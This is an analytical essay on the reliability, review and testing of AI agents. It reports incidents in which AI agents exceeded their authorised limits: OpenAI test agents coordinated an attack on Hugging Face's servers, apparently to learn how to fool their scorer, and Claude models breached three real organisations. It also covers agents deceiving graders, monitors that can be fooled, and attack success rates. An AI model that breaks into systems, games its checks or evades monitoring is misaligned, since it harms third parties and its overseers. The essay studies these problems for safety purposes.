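Few office agents have a record like Waymo's, so employers often have a person check the work before it takes effect. Whether the agent saves time depends on how long the check takes.

Suppose a person needs H minutes to do a task and R minutes to review an agent's attempt, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If the reviewer catches every failure and then does the task from scratch, the average time per task is:

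R + (1 − p)H

If a person must redo failed tasks from scratch, using an agent saves time only when reviewing its work takes less than its success rate multiplied by the time the person needs to do the task. OpenAI's agents succeed on 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, so the review of a three-hour task must take less than about 83 minutes. If an agent gets 90% of routine emails right and a person needs ten minutes to write one, the review must take less than nine minutes. Time spent writing instructions for the agent reduces the saving, but a reviewer who can repair a bad attempt instead of starting again saves more.

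An unreliable agent can be useful when its work is much quicker to check than to do. William Baude needed only a moment to confirm the one citation error his agent had found. But to be sure it had missed no others, he would have had to check every citation himself, and the agent would have saved him no time.

Skipping review saves more time but lets failures through. If an agent fails once in 100 tasks and each failure costs $10,000, failures cost an average of $100 per task. The table shows what happens if each review costs $20, ignoring the cost of redoing failed work.

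| Arrangement | Review | Average damage | Total per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Review catches every failure | $20 | $0 | $20 |
| Review catches half | $20 | $50 | $70 |
| Review catches one in ten | $20 | $90 | $110 |
| No review, but a limit of $500 on the damage | $0 | $5 | $5 |

The damage limit works best here, and it doesn't require a better agent or reviewer. But many failures, such as leaking a medical record, cause harm that a company can't easily cap the way it can cap a refund.

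The same arithmetic applies to people. An employee who costs $60 a task and makes the $10,000 mistake once in 200 tasks costs an average of $110 a task. The unreviewed agent makes the mistake twice as often but still costs less if running it costs under $10 a task. That may be a good bargain for an employer who pays for the mistakes, but not for customers if they bear the damage while the employer saves the wages. A lower average cost also doesn't protect a small business that a single $10,000 loss would ruin.

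### Reviewers who stop looking

Review is much less useful if the reviewer misses errors, and people are not good at watching a system that is usually right. IIHS warns that the monotony of supervising a Level 2 car can weaken a driver's attention, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. Zhou and colleagues found a similar weakness in people who checked chatbots' answers.

A more reliable agent may make human review less effective. In a hypothetical example, an agent fails on 10% of tasks and its reviewer catches 90% of the failures, so 1% of tasks go wrong unnoticed. A new version fails on only 2% of tasks. The reviewer now sees 49 good results for every bad one, stops reading carefully and catches only half of the failures. Unnoticed failures still affect 1% of tasks, so the better agent has not made the system any safer.

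An employer might not notice that a reviewer is missing failures. If the reviewer catches a share d of them, the average time per task is R + d(1 − p)H, which falls as d falls. A careless reviewer finds less to redo and so looks more productive. The employer can check for this by planting known errors in the work and counting how many the reviewer finds.

Assistance may not always be safer than automation. A Level 2 car relies on its driver to catch its mistakes, so it may be dangerous if the driver has stopped watching. A Level 4 car has to be safe without a driver, and its maker has to show that it is. When an employee approves everything an AI agent produces, the company has automation in practice, but it may have tested the agent only as an assistant.

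A second AI system used as a checker doesn't get bored, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. If an agent fails on 10% of tasks and an independent checker misses 10% of those failures, only 1% of tasks end in an undetected failure. If the checker is a copy of the agent and misreads each request in the same way, it may miss every failure, leaving the rate at 10%.

The checker can also be misled by the account it is given. Jang asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to work out from the companies' descriptions which vehicle had struck the other, using only where the vehicles made contact. In 26 crashes, the contact points on the official form showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. The model reached the same conclusion in only seven, and Jang thinks it drifted towards the companies' framing. An AI reviewer that relies on an agent's own report of its work could be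 misled in the same way.

### How companies used limits in 2026

Companies that use agents disagree about how much to leave unreviewed. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes two surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat about production changes, which are changes to live software and systems. In July, 75% of respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents said their organisations either allowed some production changes without human review or were building systems to allow them within a year. In August, the share was 56%.

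Most of these organisations still required review. In August, 32% allowed unreviewed changes, but only for particular low-risk agents or changes, and another 24% were working towards allowing them. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

The fall may be smaller than it looks. VentureBeat surveyed separate, self-selected groups of readers and panel members, and August had only 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations with autonomous agents. Chance alone could move the August figure by about nine points either way. More of the August respondents had the final say over buying AI, though the share also fell among those buyers, from 88% to 61%. In the same month, use of OpenAI's evaluation tools supposedly jumped from 31% to 59%. Companies rarely change their tools that fast, so the two groups probably differed in other ways too.

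The August figures are more useful than the trend because they describe organisations that choose between assistance and automation one task at a time, which is close to deploying AI within limits. They also suggest caution about relying on automatic tests. Among respondents whose organisations test AI before release, 61% said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers during the previous year. That is a share of respondents, not a failure rate for AI features, since a company with hundreds of features would count the same as a company with one.

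In September 2026, Meta was testing a "human concierge" for Muse, its personal AI agent, which can phone US businesses to book a haircut or ask for a quote. Contractors made some of the calls in place of the AI. The Business Times' *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse* reports that human callers raised the success rate to between 95% and 98% in some tests. A Meta vice-president said the rate for AI calls was lower but did not say by how much.

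Intelligence was only part of the problem. Shivam writes in *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* that Meta enabled the feature for half of its employees, one of whom had seen an insurance company repeatedly hang up on Muse after recognising that the caller was an AI. Unless it lied about being an AI, a system with perfect human judgment would have had the same trouble.

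The human callers brought new risks. Employees worried that private information would reach call centres, and one reported that a contractor had made a racist reference while negotiating his internet bill. Meta withdrew the feature for the time being, and the vice-president admitted that the company should not have begun the test without proper disclosure. Hidden help also misleads users about how reliable the agent is. Someone who sees 95% of calls succeed may trust Muse with an important one, without knowing that a person made the earlier calls.

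Google had used a similar arrangement for Duplex, an earlier system that phoned restaurants and other businesses. Google limited Duplex to a few kinds of call and designed it to detect when it could not finish one and signal a human operator. When it learned a new kind of call, experienced operators supervised it live until it was good enough. Shivam recounts that in 2019 about a quarter of Duplex calls began with a human caller and 15% of the rest needed a person to step in, so even this narrow job required people for about 36% of calls.

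## How unreliable systems can still do harm, and whether bad values are a separate problem

AI that isn't reliable enough to deploy can still do serious harm, because useful work and harm often need very different success rates. A company that lets an agent answer its customers needs it to succeed nearly every time, so an agent that needs a person's help with a third of its phone calls isn't good enough. But someone who uses an agent to break into computer networks may need it to succeed only once.

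### One success in many tries

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, measured a success rate of this kind in April 2026. It built a simulated company network and directed AI models to take it over. The attack had 32 steps, and AISI estimated that it would take people 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt.

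No company would keep a bookkeeper who finished the accounts three times in ten. But if each attack has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is:

1 − 0.7^10 = 97%

If an agent succeeds in 30% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds (pass@10) is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. The chance that all ten succeed (pass^10) is 0.3^10, or about six in a million. An agent that would almost certainly fail at a job requiring ten successes in a row could therefore still almost certainly commit a burglary if it had ten tries and needed only one to work.

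| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in ten | All ten succeed | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | practically never | 299 |
| 10% | 65% | practically never | 29 |
| 30% | 97% | 0.0006% | 9 |
| 60% | 99.99% | 0.6% | 4 |

In AISI's tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three. The difference matters little to an attacker with ten tries, because at least one success is already very likely at a 30% success rate. But an employer who needs ten good results in a row is still very unlikely to get them at 60%. A model can therefore become dangerous long before it becomes reliable if one success is enough to cause harm.

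Real attempts are not independent. Like the steady agent in the earlier example, a model might always break into 30% of networks and never into the rest, so retrying on the same network would not help. But many attackers don't care whose network they get into, and one who tried ten networks at random would have a 97% chance of getting into at least one.

Failed attempts can also be costly. AISI's network had no active defenders, and the model paid no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure gives the defenders a chance q of noticing the attacker and shutting it out for good. With unlimited tries, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is:

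p / (p + (1 − p)q)

If p is 30%, this comes to 81% when the defenders notice one failure in ten, 46% when they notice half and 30% when they notice every one. Good monitoring removes the benefit of retrying, so the attacker then needs a reliable agent too. Harms that require an agent to stay hidden for months also need a reliable one.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, although nobody had asked them to. The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a software weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

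METR and a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to exchange messages (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained some private data.

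Within hours of making contact, the agents had already found a way to produce the flag for any task, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check whether they had got it in the intended way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI gives more weight to the explanation that they were looking for solutions online. Either way, the attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how they got the flag.

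The agents had the skill to break in, and sharing what they found made each agent's own success rate much less important. One agent found working login details and posted them, and later found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems that hundreds of other agents were using within hours. Many of their other projects failed, and the agents often got in each other's way, but the group needed only a few successes.

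An agent can take part in such an attack and still be an unreliable assistant. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI has since released, accounted for about 5% of the activity. An internal research model accounted for most of the rest. METR's investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to help analyse the huge volume of records and listed their reliance on "often-unreliable AI agents" as a limitation.

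The agents' judgment was bad. They rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible, even though some were impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents also accepted permission from others who had no right to give it, a mistake a competent employee would know to avoid. One agent recognised that it should not harm real systems and paused, but it carried on when another agent posted "GO".

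It is harder to say how far the agents' values were at fault. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. A few refused. So for most of the agents, knowing that the attack was wrong had too little influence on what they did. There is less evidence of malice. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Greenblatt adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although they tried hard to deceive the scorer.

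OpenAI's set-up made all of this possible. It ran the tests with weaker safeguards than it uses for its products and without the monitors it used on much of its other work. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several earlier signs. One OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in July didn't understand what was happening. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI did not learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face until about a week afterwards.

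OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the ChatGPT product's instructions and software. This supports the view that safety depends on the whole product, not only the model. But the tests involved tens of thousands of agents, and at that scale even a hundredth of the original risk could be too much.

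### Three organisations breached in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. According to Paganini's *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (2026), the models were supposed to look for flags in fictional networks, but a misconfigured test let them reach real ones.

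The main fault was therefore in the human set-up, since the models were doing the kind of work they had been given, but on the wrong targets. The models' judgment also failed. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that all three models wrongly assumed they were still in a simulation. The earliest incident happened in April, but Anthropic didn't find it until July.

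Paganini writes that each model behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real. A model that overlooks such evidence has poor judgment, but if it understands the evidence and carries on, something is wrong with its values. We can't tell from the incidents which model is best in this respect, because each was working on a different exercise.

The breaches were rare. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, notes that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six that were affected, or about one in 23,500. If each run independently carried that risk, 1,000 runs would have about a 4% chance of at least one breach, and 100,000 runs would have about a 99% chance. An agent that almost always behaves well can still be likely to do harm if enough copies run for long enough. The true risk depends heavily on how often testers misconfigure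 a test, so this rate is weak evidence about agents in ordinary use.

The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies and wants independent researchers to investigate the motives behind the worst ones. METR's report on the spring of 2026 found that agents faced with hard tasks routinely acted deceptively or overreached to complete them or to appear to have done so. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken an egregious action to gain long-term power. The usual problem so far is an agent that pursues its task with too little regard for anything else.

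### Whether bad values are a kind of unreliability

More dependable agents would not necessarily have left Hugging Face alone. They might have broken in sooner.

An AI agent that handles insurance claims, if its developer rewarded it for reducing payouts, could learn to reject valid claims from people who are unlikely to appeal. It would reject the same claims every time, however the customer worded them, and accurately predict which customers would give up. It would be consistent, robust and well calibrated, so it would do well on most of the reliability measures that Rabanser and colleagues use. Their safety measure would detect this behavior only if somebody had given the agent a rule against rejecting valid claims and checked whether it followed the rule.

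One could reasonably call this unreliability, since the agent's real job is to pay valid claims and it consistently fails to do so. But that label makes the problem harder to see, because a reliability test compares the agent's results with a standard, and the standard can be wrong too. If the insurer scores the agent by how much money it saves, the agent will pass the test even though it fails to pay valid claims.

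Improving reliability also affects the two problems differently. Raising an agent's success rate from 30% to 90% triples the good or harm it does, depending on its aim. Better reliability therefore at least partly answers step 1 of the original argument, but it can make the worry behind step 2 more serious.

### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of AI's error comes from the same mistake each time and how much comes from erratic results. They used a standard piece of statistics:

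error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results differ from one another. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 when an agent always makes the same mistake and 1 when its mistakes cancel out on average.

| Refunds the agent gives | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
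|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 every time | 400 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| $80 half the time, $120 half the time | 0 | 400 | 400 | 1 |
| $60 half the time, $100 half the time | 400 | 400 | 800 | 0.5 |

The agent that always pays $80 might have the wrong aim, such as saving its employer money, or it might just have misread the refund policy. Bias shows that the mistake is systematic, but not whether bad values caused it.

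Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family of models on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. They usually ran each task at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but variance made up a considerably larger share of their error.

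Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions but at least as incoherent on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical curve. The larger models reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

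Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a bad goal. If so, developers can address many of them. Averaging the answers from several attempts reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts, though it left bias unchanged. But averaging can't correct an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a database.

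The finding about size is weaker than it sounds. If an agent passes a pass-or-fail task with probability p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). These add up to 1 − p, so the error-incoherence, which is the variance's share of the total, is p. A small model that always fails a hard task scores 0, while a larger one that succeeds 40% of the time scores 0.4. The larger model looks more incoherent only because it has started to succeed. The researchers used a different formula for multiple-choice questions, though they say the alternatives gave similar results. This objection doesn't explain why longer attempts at the same question were more incoherent at about the same accuracy.

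Hägele and colleagues point out a more important limit themselves. They could measure bias only on tasks with a known right answer, and they believe the goals set for those tasks matched what people wanted. They expect bias to dominate as models improve when developers reward the wrong thing, because a better model will pursue the wrong goal more steadily.

This may be what happened at OpenAI. The company found that attempts to cheat by probing hidden files and system settings had become more common during a training run that contributed to its internal model, and that the training had then reinforced them. METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board around the time of the attack quickly joined in. That looks much more like bias than variance. However, the agents were reading one another's messages, so hundreds may have copied one bad decision. Their agreement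 is therefore weaker evidence of a shared aim than agreement across the same number of separate runs would be.

### How to test moral competence

Moral competence means noticing what matters morally in a situation and acting on it because it matters. Asking a model whether hacking is wrong doesn't test this, since the model can learn the acceptable answer from its training data. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would probably have answered correctly, because some of them wrote that the attack was wrong before they joined it.

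Asking a model to choose between two actions gives better evidence. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave more than 20 models 3,000 dilemmas in which each choice favoured different values. In one, an AI system finds that another AI has been falsifying its medical results, but exposing it would halt trials that are helping dying patients. The researchers counted each choice as a win for the values it favoured, such as truthfulness over care, and ranked 16 values with a rating system like the one used in chess.

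These rankings had little relation to the rankings the models gave when asked directly. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both ranked privacy 14th out of 16 when asked to compare values, but first when they had to choose an action. Across all 16 values, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The values that a model's choices revealed also helped predict risky behaviour on a separate test.

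Both models have since been replaced, but testing newer ones wouldn't fix the method's weaknesses. Another AI model wrote the dilemmas and decided which values each choice represented. The models also only stated which action they would choose, without having to carry it out. The agent that attacked Hugging Face also made the right choice at first, when it paused, but it went ahead after getting a message telling it to.

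Testers could use pairs of similar cases to check whether an agent responds to the right facts. If two customers ask for the same refund and differ only in their names, the agent should make the same decision for both. If one of them lied about the purchase, the decisions should differ. Suppose a tester uses 100 pairs in which the right decisions differ. An agent that refuses everybody will get half of the 200 decisions right but none of the 100 pairs, so scoring whole pairs would expose an agent that had learned only a safe-looking habit like this.

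Tests of conduct could recreate the pressures that led OpenAI's agents to misbehave. A tester could give an agent an impossible task and a way to report that it is impossible, send it a message from another agent falsely granting permission, or leave a password where the agent will find it. OpenAI says it is adding rewards for agents that identify broken tasks, ask for clarification or stop safely, and building training exercises that teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions.

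An agent given such training may learn to recognise the exercise and behave well only during it. OpenAI's agents had spent days reasoning about how their scorer worked. Testers can keep some cases secret and read the agent's reasoning to see why it stopped. METR found in its spring report that monitoring this reasoning was likely to work, because the most advanced models still reasoned in ordinary language on hard tasks. But it also found that the monitors companies used varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled.

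### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour, not a lack of intelligence. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI did release its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and early impressions were mixed. The blogger thezvi had complained that it misreads what users want, and also thinks it tends to aim for whatever an automatic grader will reward and to go beyond its task. The media company Every tried the model on its own work, and nobody on its team of 30 switched back to it. Users working on difficult mathematics were much happier, and one said it had finished a project that had taken two months with another model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised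 the new models' intelligence but admitted that the company had more to do to make them "nice to work with".

These are commentators' impressions, and at least one measurement conflicts with them. The research firm SemiAnalysis gave GPT-6.2 Astra 37.6% for alignment on the firm's own test, about four times the previous best of 9.3%. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, in which the model asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. Both judgments could be right, because a model that scores 37.6% could still behave badly in many cases, and an agent that has learned to ask before it touches a medical record may still misunderstand what a programmer wants.

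No test is likely to show that a system's values are entirely right, and some philosophers and roboticists think nobody could build such a system. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) argues that people disagree about which values to choose and who should choose them, that values change over time, and that nobody can encode every exception. The paper is about robots that keep learning after release, but most of these difficulties apply to office agents too. It compares the problem to building a playground, where a designer can't stop children from falling but can keep them from falling far or landing on something hard. It considers the remaining harm acceptable only if that harm is limited and justified and people can revise their assessment of the risk.

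If they are right, a full grasp of human values is an impossible standard for deployment, and step 2 will be true of every AI system ever built. But their alternative works only if the limits hold. OpenAI had tested the barrier around its agents before July, and the agents still got through it by combining weaknesses that nobody knew about. Unlike a playground fence, a barrier around AI agents may have to withstand days of attempts to find a way out.

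## How much testing can prove about a failure rate

Breaches of real organisations happened in about one in 23,500 of Anthropic's test runs, so a tester who watched 1,000 runs would probably have missed them. Whether a system is safe to deploy often depends on failures this rare, so testers need to know how many runs without a failure it takes to show that an agent almost never fails.

### The 3/n rule

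Suppose an agent fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. Its chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A clean run becomes less likely as p rises, so a tester can look for the value of p at which the run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

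p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean trials. If the true rate were higher, a clean run that long would happen less than 5% of the time. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n. The 95% bound doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 3/n. That chance also depends on how common good agents were before testing. If nearly every agent a company tested were bad, many of those that passed would have passed by luck.

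| Clean trials in a row | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

For very short tests, 3/n is too rough and the tester has to solve the equation exactly. Five passes out of five rule out only success rates below 55%. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times under the same conditions. That is enough to compare agents across many tasks, but it shows little about any single task an employer cares about.

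Establishing that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. An agent that handles 1,000 requests a day would complete them in three days, provided somebody could check every result. At the same pace, it would take 300 days to establish a success rate of 99.999%, the top of the range at which Rabanser's team thinks reliability would stop being an issue.

A good agent can still fail such a test. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the claim requires, has only a 74% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If the agent fails one trial, the tester needs about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim. If it fails two, the tester needs about 6,300. The tester should set the rules before testing starts, because someone who keeps extending a test until the result looks good will approve bad agents more than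 5% of the time.

Aviation has a much stricter target: the US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours, as Rabanser and colleagues note. Showing that a system meets this target would take about three billion hours without a catastrophic error, or roughly 340,000 years for a single aircraft. The target is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

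Other dangerous jobs may need much less reliability. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of surgery, where people fail often enough that even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk.

### Software too dependable to test

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no feasible amount of testing could show that software was dependable enough to control an aircraft or a nuclear reactor. They considered a system that should fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. A tester would expect to wait 1.1 million years for the first failure with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

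Fixing faults as they appear and projecting the improvement forward doesn't avoid the problem. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed its first six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

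Engineers sometimes have several teams write the same program separately and use the majority's answer. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and fail independently, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion. But an input that causes one version to fail is probably a hard one, so the others are more likely to fail on it too. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Proving that versions fail independently at very low rates would take as much testing as proving the whole system safe. A company that uses one AI model to check another has the same problem.

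Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by working out what an observer should expect after a clean run. If the observer starts with no opinion about the software and sees it run for T hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is:

T / (T + t)

Software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has even odds of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only about one chance in 1,000 of lasting another million. An observer who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million hours without failure must have been almost that confident before the test began.

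Longer testing also brings smaller and smaller gains. In one command and control system, the estimated average time to failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose almost 12-fold. Testers tend to find the common faults first, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

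The lowest failure rate that testing can demonstrate depends on the system, the budget and the other evidence available, so no single limit applies to all software. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that other writers had attributed to them fixed limits they had never proposed, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. An agent that sorts emails needs only a modest claim about its reliability, which a few thousand trials may support.

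### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research organisation RAND, applied the same mathematics to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. They calculated that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

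Stronger claims require much more driving.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, after a test with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The estimated rate is within 20% of the true one, for a car as safe as human drivers | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is lower than the human rate, for a car that is 20% safer (with an 80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million |

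The distances in the last row are so long because the tester has to distinguish between two similar rates. They would be shorter for a car that was much safer than human drivers. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so testing the injury rate takes about a seventieth of the distance.

Waymo's cars had covered almost 275 million driverless miles by June 2026, largely by carrying passengers, so the company had to deploy its cars to get the evidence. Kalra and Paddock expected this difficulty. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety, and that some uncertainty would remain when the cars went on sale even if developers also used other methods. They therefore recommended pilot studies and rules that regulators could revise as evidence came in.

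### Ways to shorten the test

A tester who already has good reason to trust a system can manage with fewer trials. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, propose a cautious way to use such reasons. An assessor states how confident they are that the developers met a strict goal, and the method assumes the worst about everything the assessor leaves unstated. After n clean trials, the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is within a required limit is at least:

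θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − L)^n]

Here θ is the assessor's confidence before the test that the developers met the strict goal g, and L is the required limit. Suppose the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 and the goal is 1 in 10,000. An assessor who starts 90% confident in the goal needs about 830 trials without a failure to become 95% confident that the system meets the limit. One who starts at 50% needs about 3,270. This 95% is a degree of belief about the system, unlike the 95% in the 3/n rule, so the two results are not directly comparable.

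Most of the saving comes from the initial 90%, which itself needs evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest using the record of similar systems that passed similar checks, or the reliability of simple safety devices that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop. For an office agent, a spending limit enforced by ordinary software could serve the same purpose.

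A developer's good record is weaker evidence than it may seem. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer who starts with no opinion and has seen a development method succeed n times out of n should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five safe products, that is only 86%. That figure assumes that the sixth product is like the first five, which may not be true of a new AI model.

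Simulation provides more trials. By 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo had driven more than 10 billion miles in simulation, compared with just over 20 million on real roads. But a simulated mile can replace a real one only if the simulator reproduces whatever makes real driving dangerous, including things its builders never thought of. The tester also has to recognise failures correctly. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubt had become whether the test software and its scoring could be trusted. If the scoring misses half of all failures, 3,000 trials with no recorded failures show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 500.

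Scoring the results can also take most of the testing time. Butler and Finelli calculated that a tester could check even their billion-mission target in 1.3 years if the system received only one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second. For an AI agent that makes one important decision a day, the same number of tests would take more than 47,000 years if a person needed an hour to judge each decision.

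Testers can also count near misses, which are more common than accidents. If one near miss in 100 turns into an accident, an accident rate below 1 in 1,000 corresponds to a near-miss rate below 1 in 10, and about 30 trials without a near miss can show that. The method assumes the tester knows this ratio and that it stays the same. Waymo's cars fail differently from people, so a ratio taken from human drivers could be badly wrong for the cars.

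For a similar reason, Zhao and colleagues warn against judging a self-driving car's safety by extrapolating the trend in how often a human has to take over. A developer could halve the number of take-overs by fixing dozens of harmless faults while leaving a deadly one in place.

### When past trials stop being a guide

All of these methods assume that the test resembles real use. The same software can be much more reliable in one setting than in another, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a result from one to the other. The problem is worse for AI agents because people can ask them for almost anything. If the test leaves out a kind of request that makes up 2% of real use, the agent could still fail 2% of real requests, no matter how many tests it passes.

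Updates make old results less relevant. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a bad fix can do any amount of damage, so regaining confidence in a repaired program may require another long run. Zhao and colleagues offer a way to carry some of the evidence over to a new version, provided the assessor has grounds for believing that the new version is probably no worse. Those grounds may be weak for an AI model, because retraining can change behaviour that the developer never meant to touch. The 300-day test of a 99.999% success rate could easily still be running when the model is replaced, since leading developers now release new ones every few months. Princeton University recommends repeating tests at regular intervals, in case an agent gets worse without anyone noticing.

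Failures also tend to come in clusters. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes how a sudden change in driving conditions could lead a driverless car to make one mistake after another. In an office, an agent that saved a wrong note about a customer might mishandle that customer's requests all week.

Repeating the same tasks can make the evidence look stronger than it is. If an agent passed each of 26 airline tasks five times, its 130 clean runs would seem to put its failure rate below 2.3%. But if the agent always gets the same result on a given task, the four repeats add no evidence, and the tester has only 26 independent trials, which put the failure rate below 11%.

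Salako and Zhao found that when an assessor doubts that trials are independent, a perfect record can be less reassuring than one with a few failures. The reason may be that a long run without failures might come from a reliable system, or from an unreliable one whose good results come in long streaks. A few scattered failures would at least suggest that one failure doesn't lead to another. Salako and Zhao also found that testing is futile if the assessor starts with too little confidence, because good results will eventually lower that confidence further.

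### Models that recognise a test

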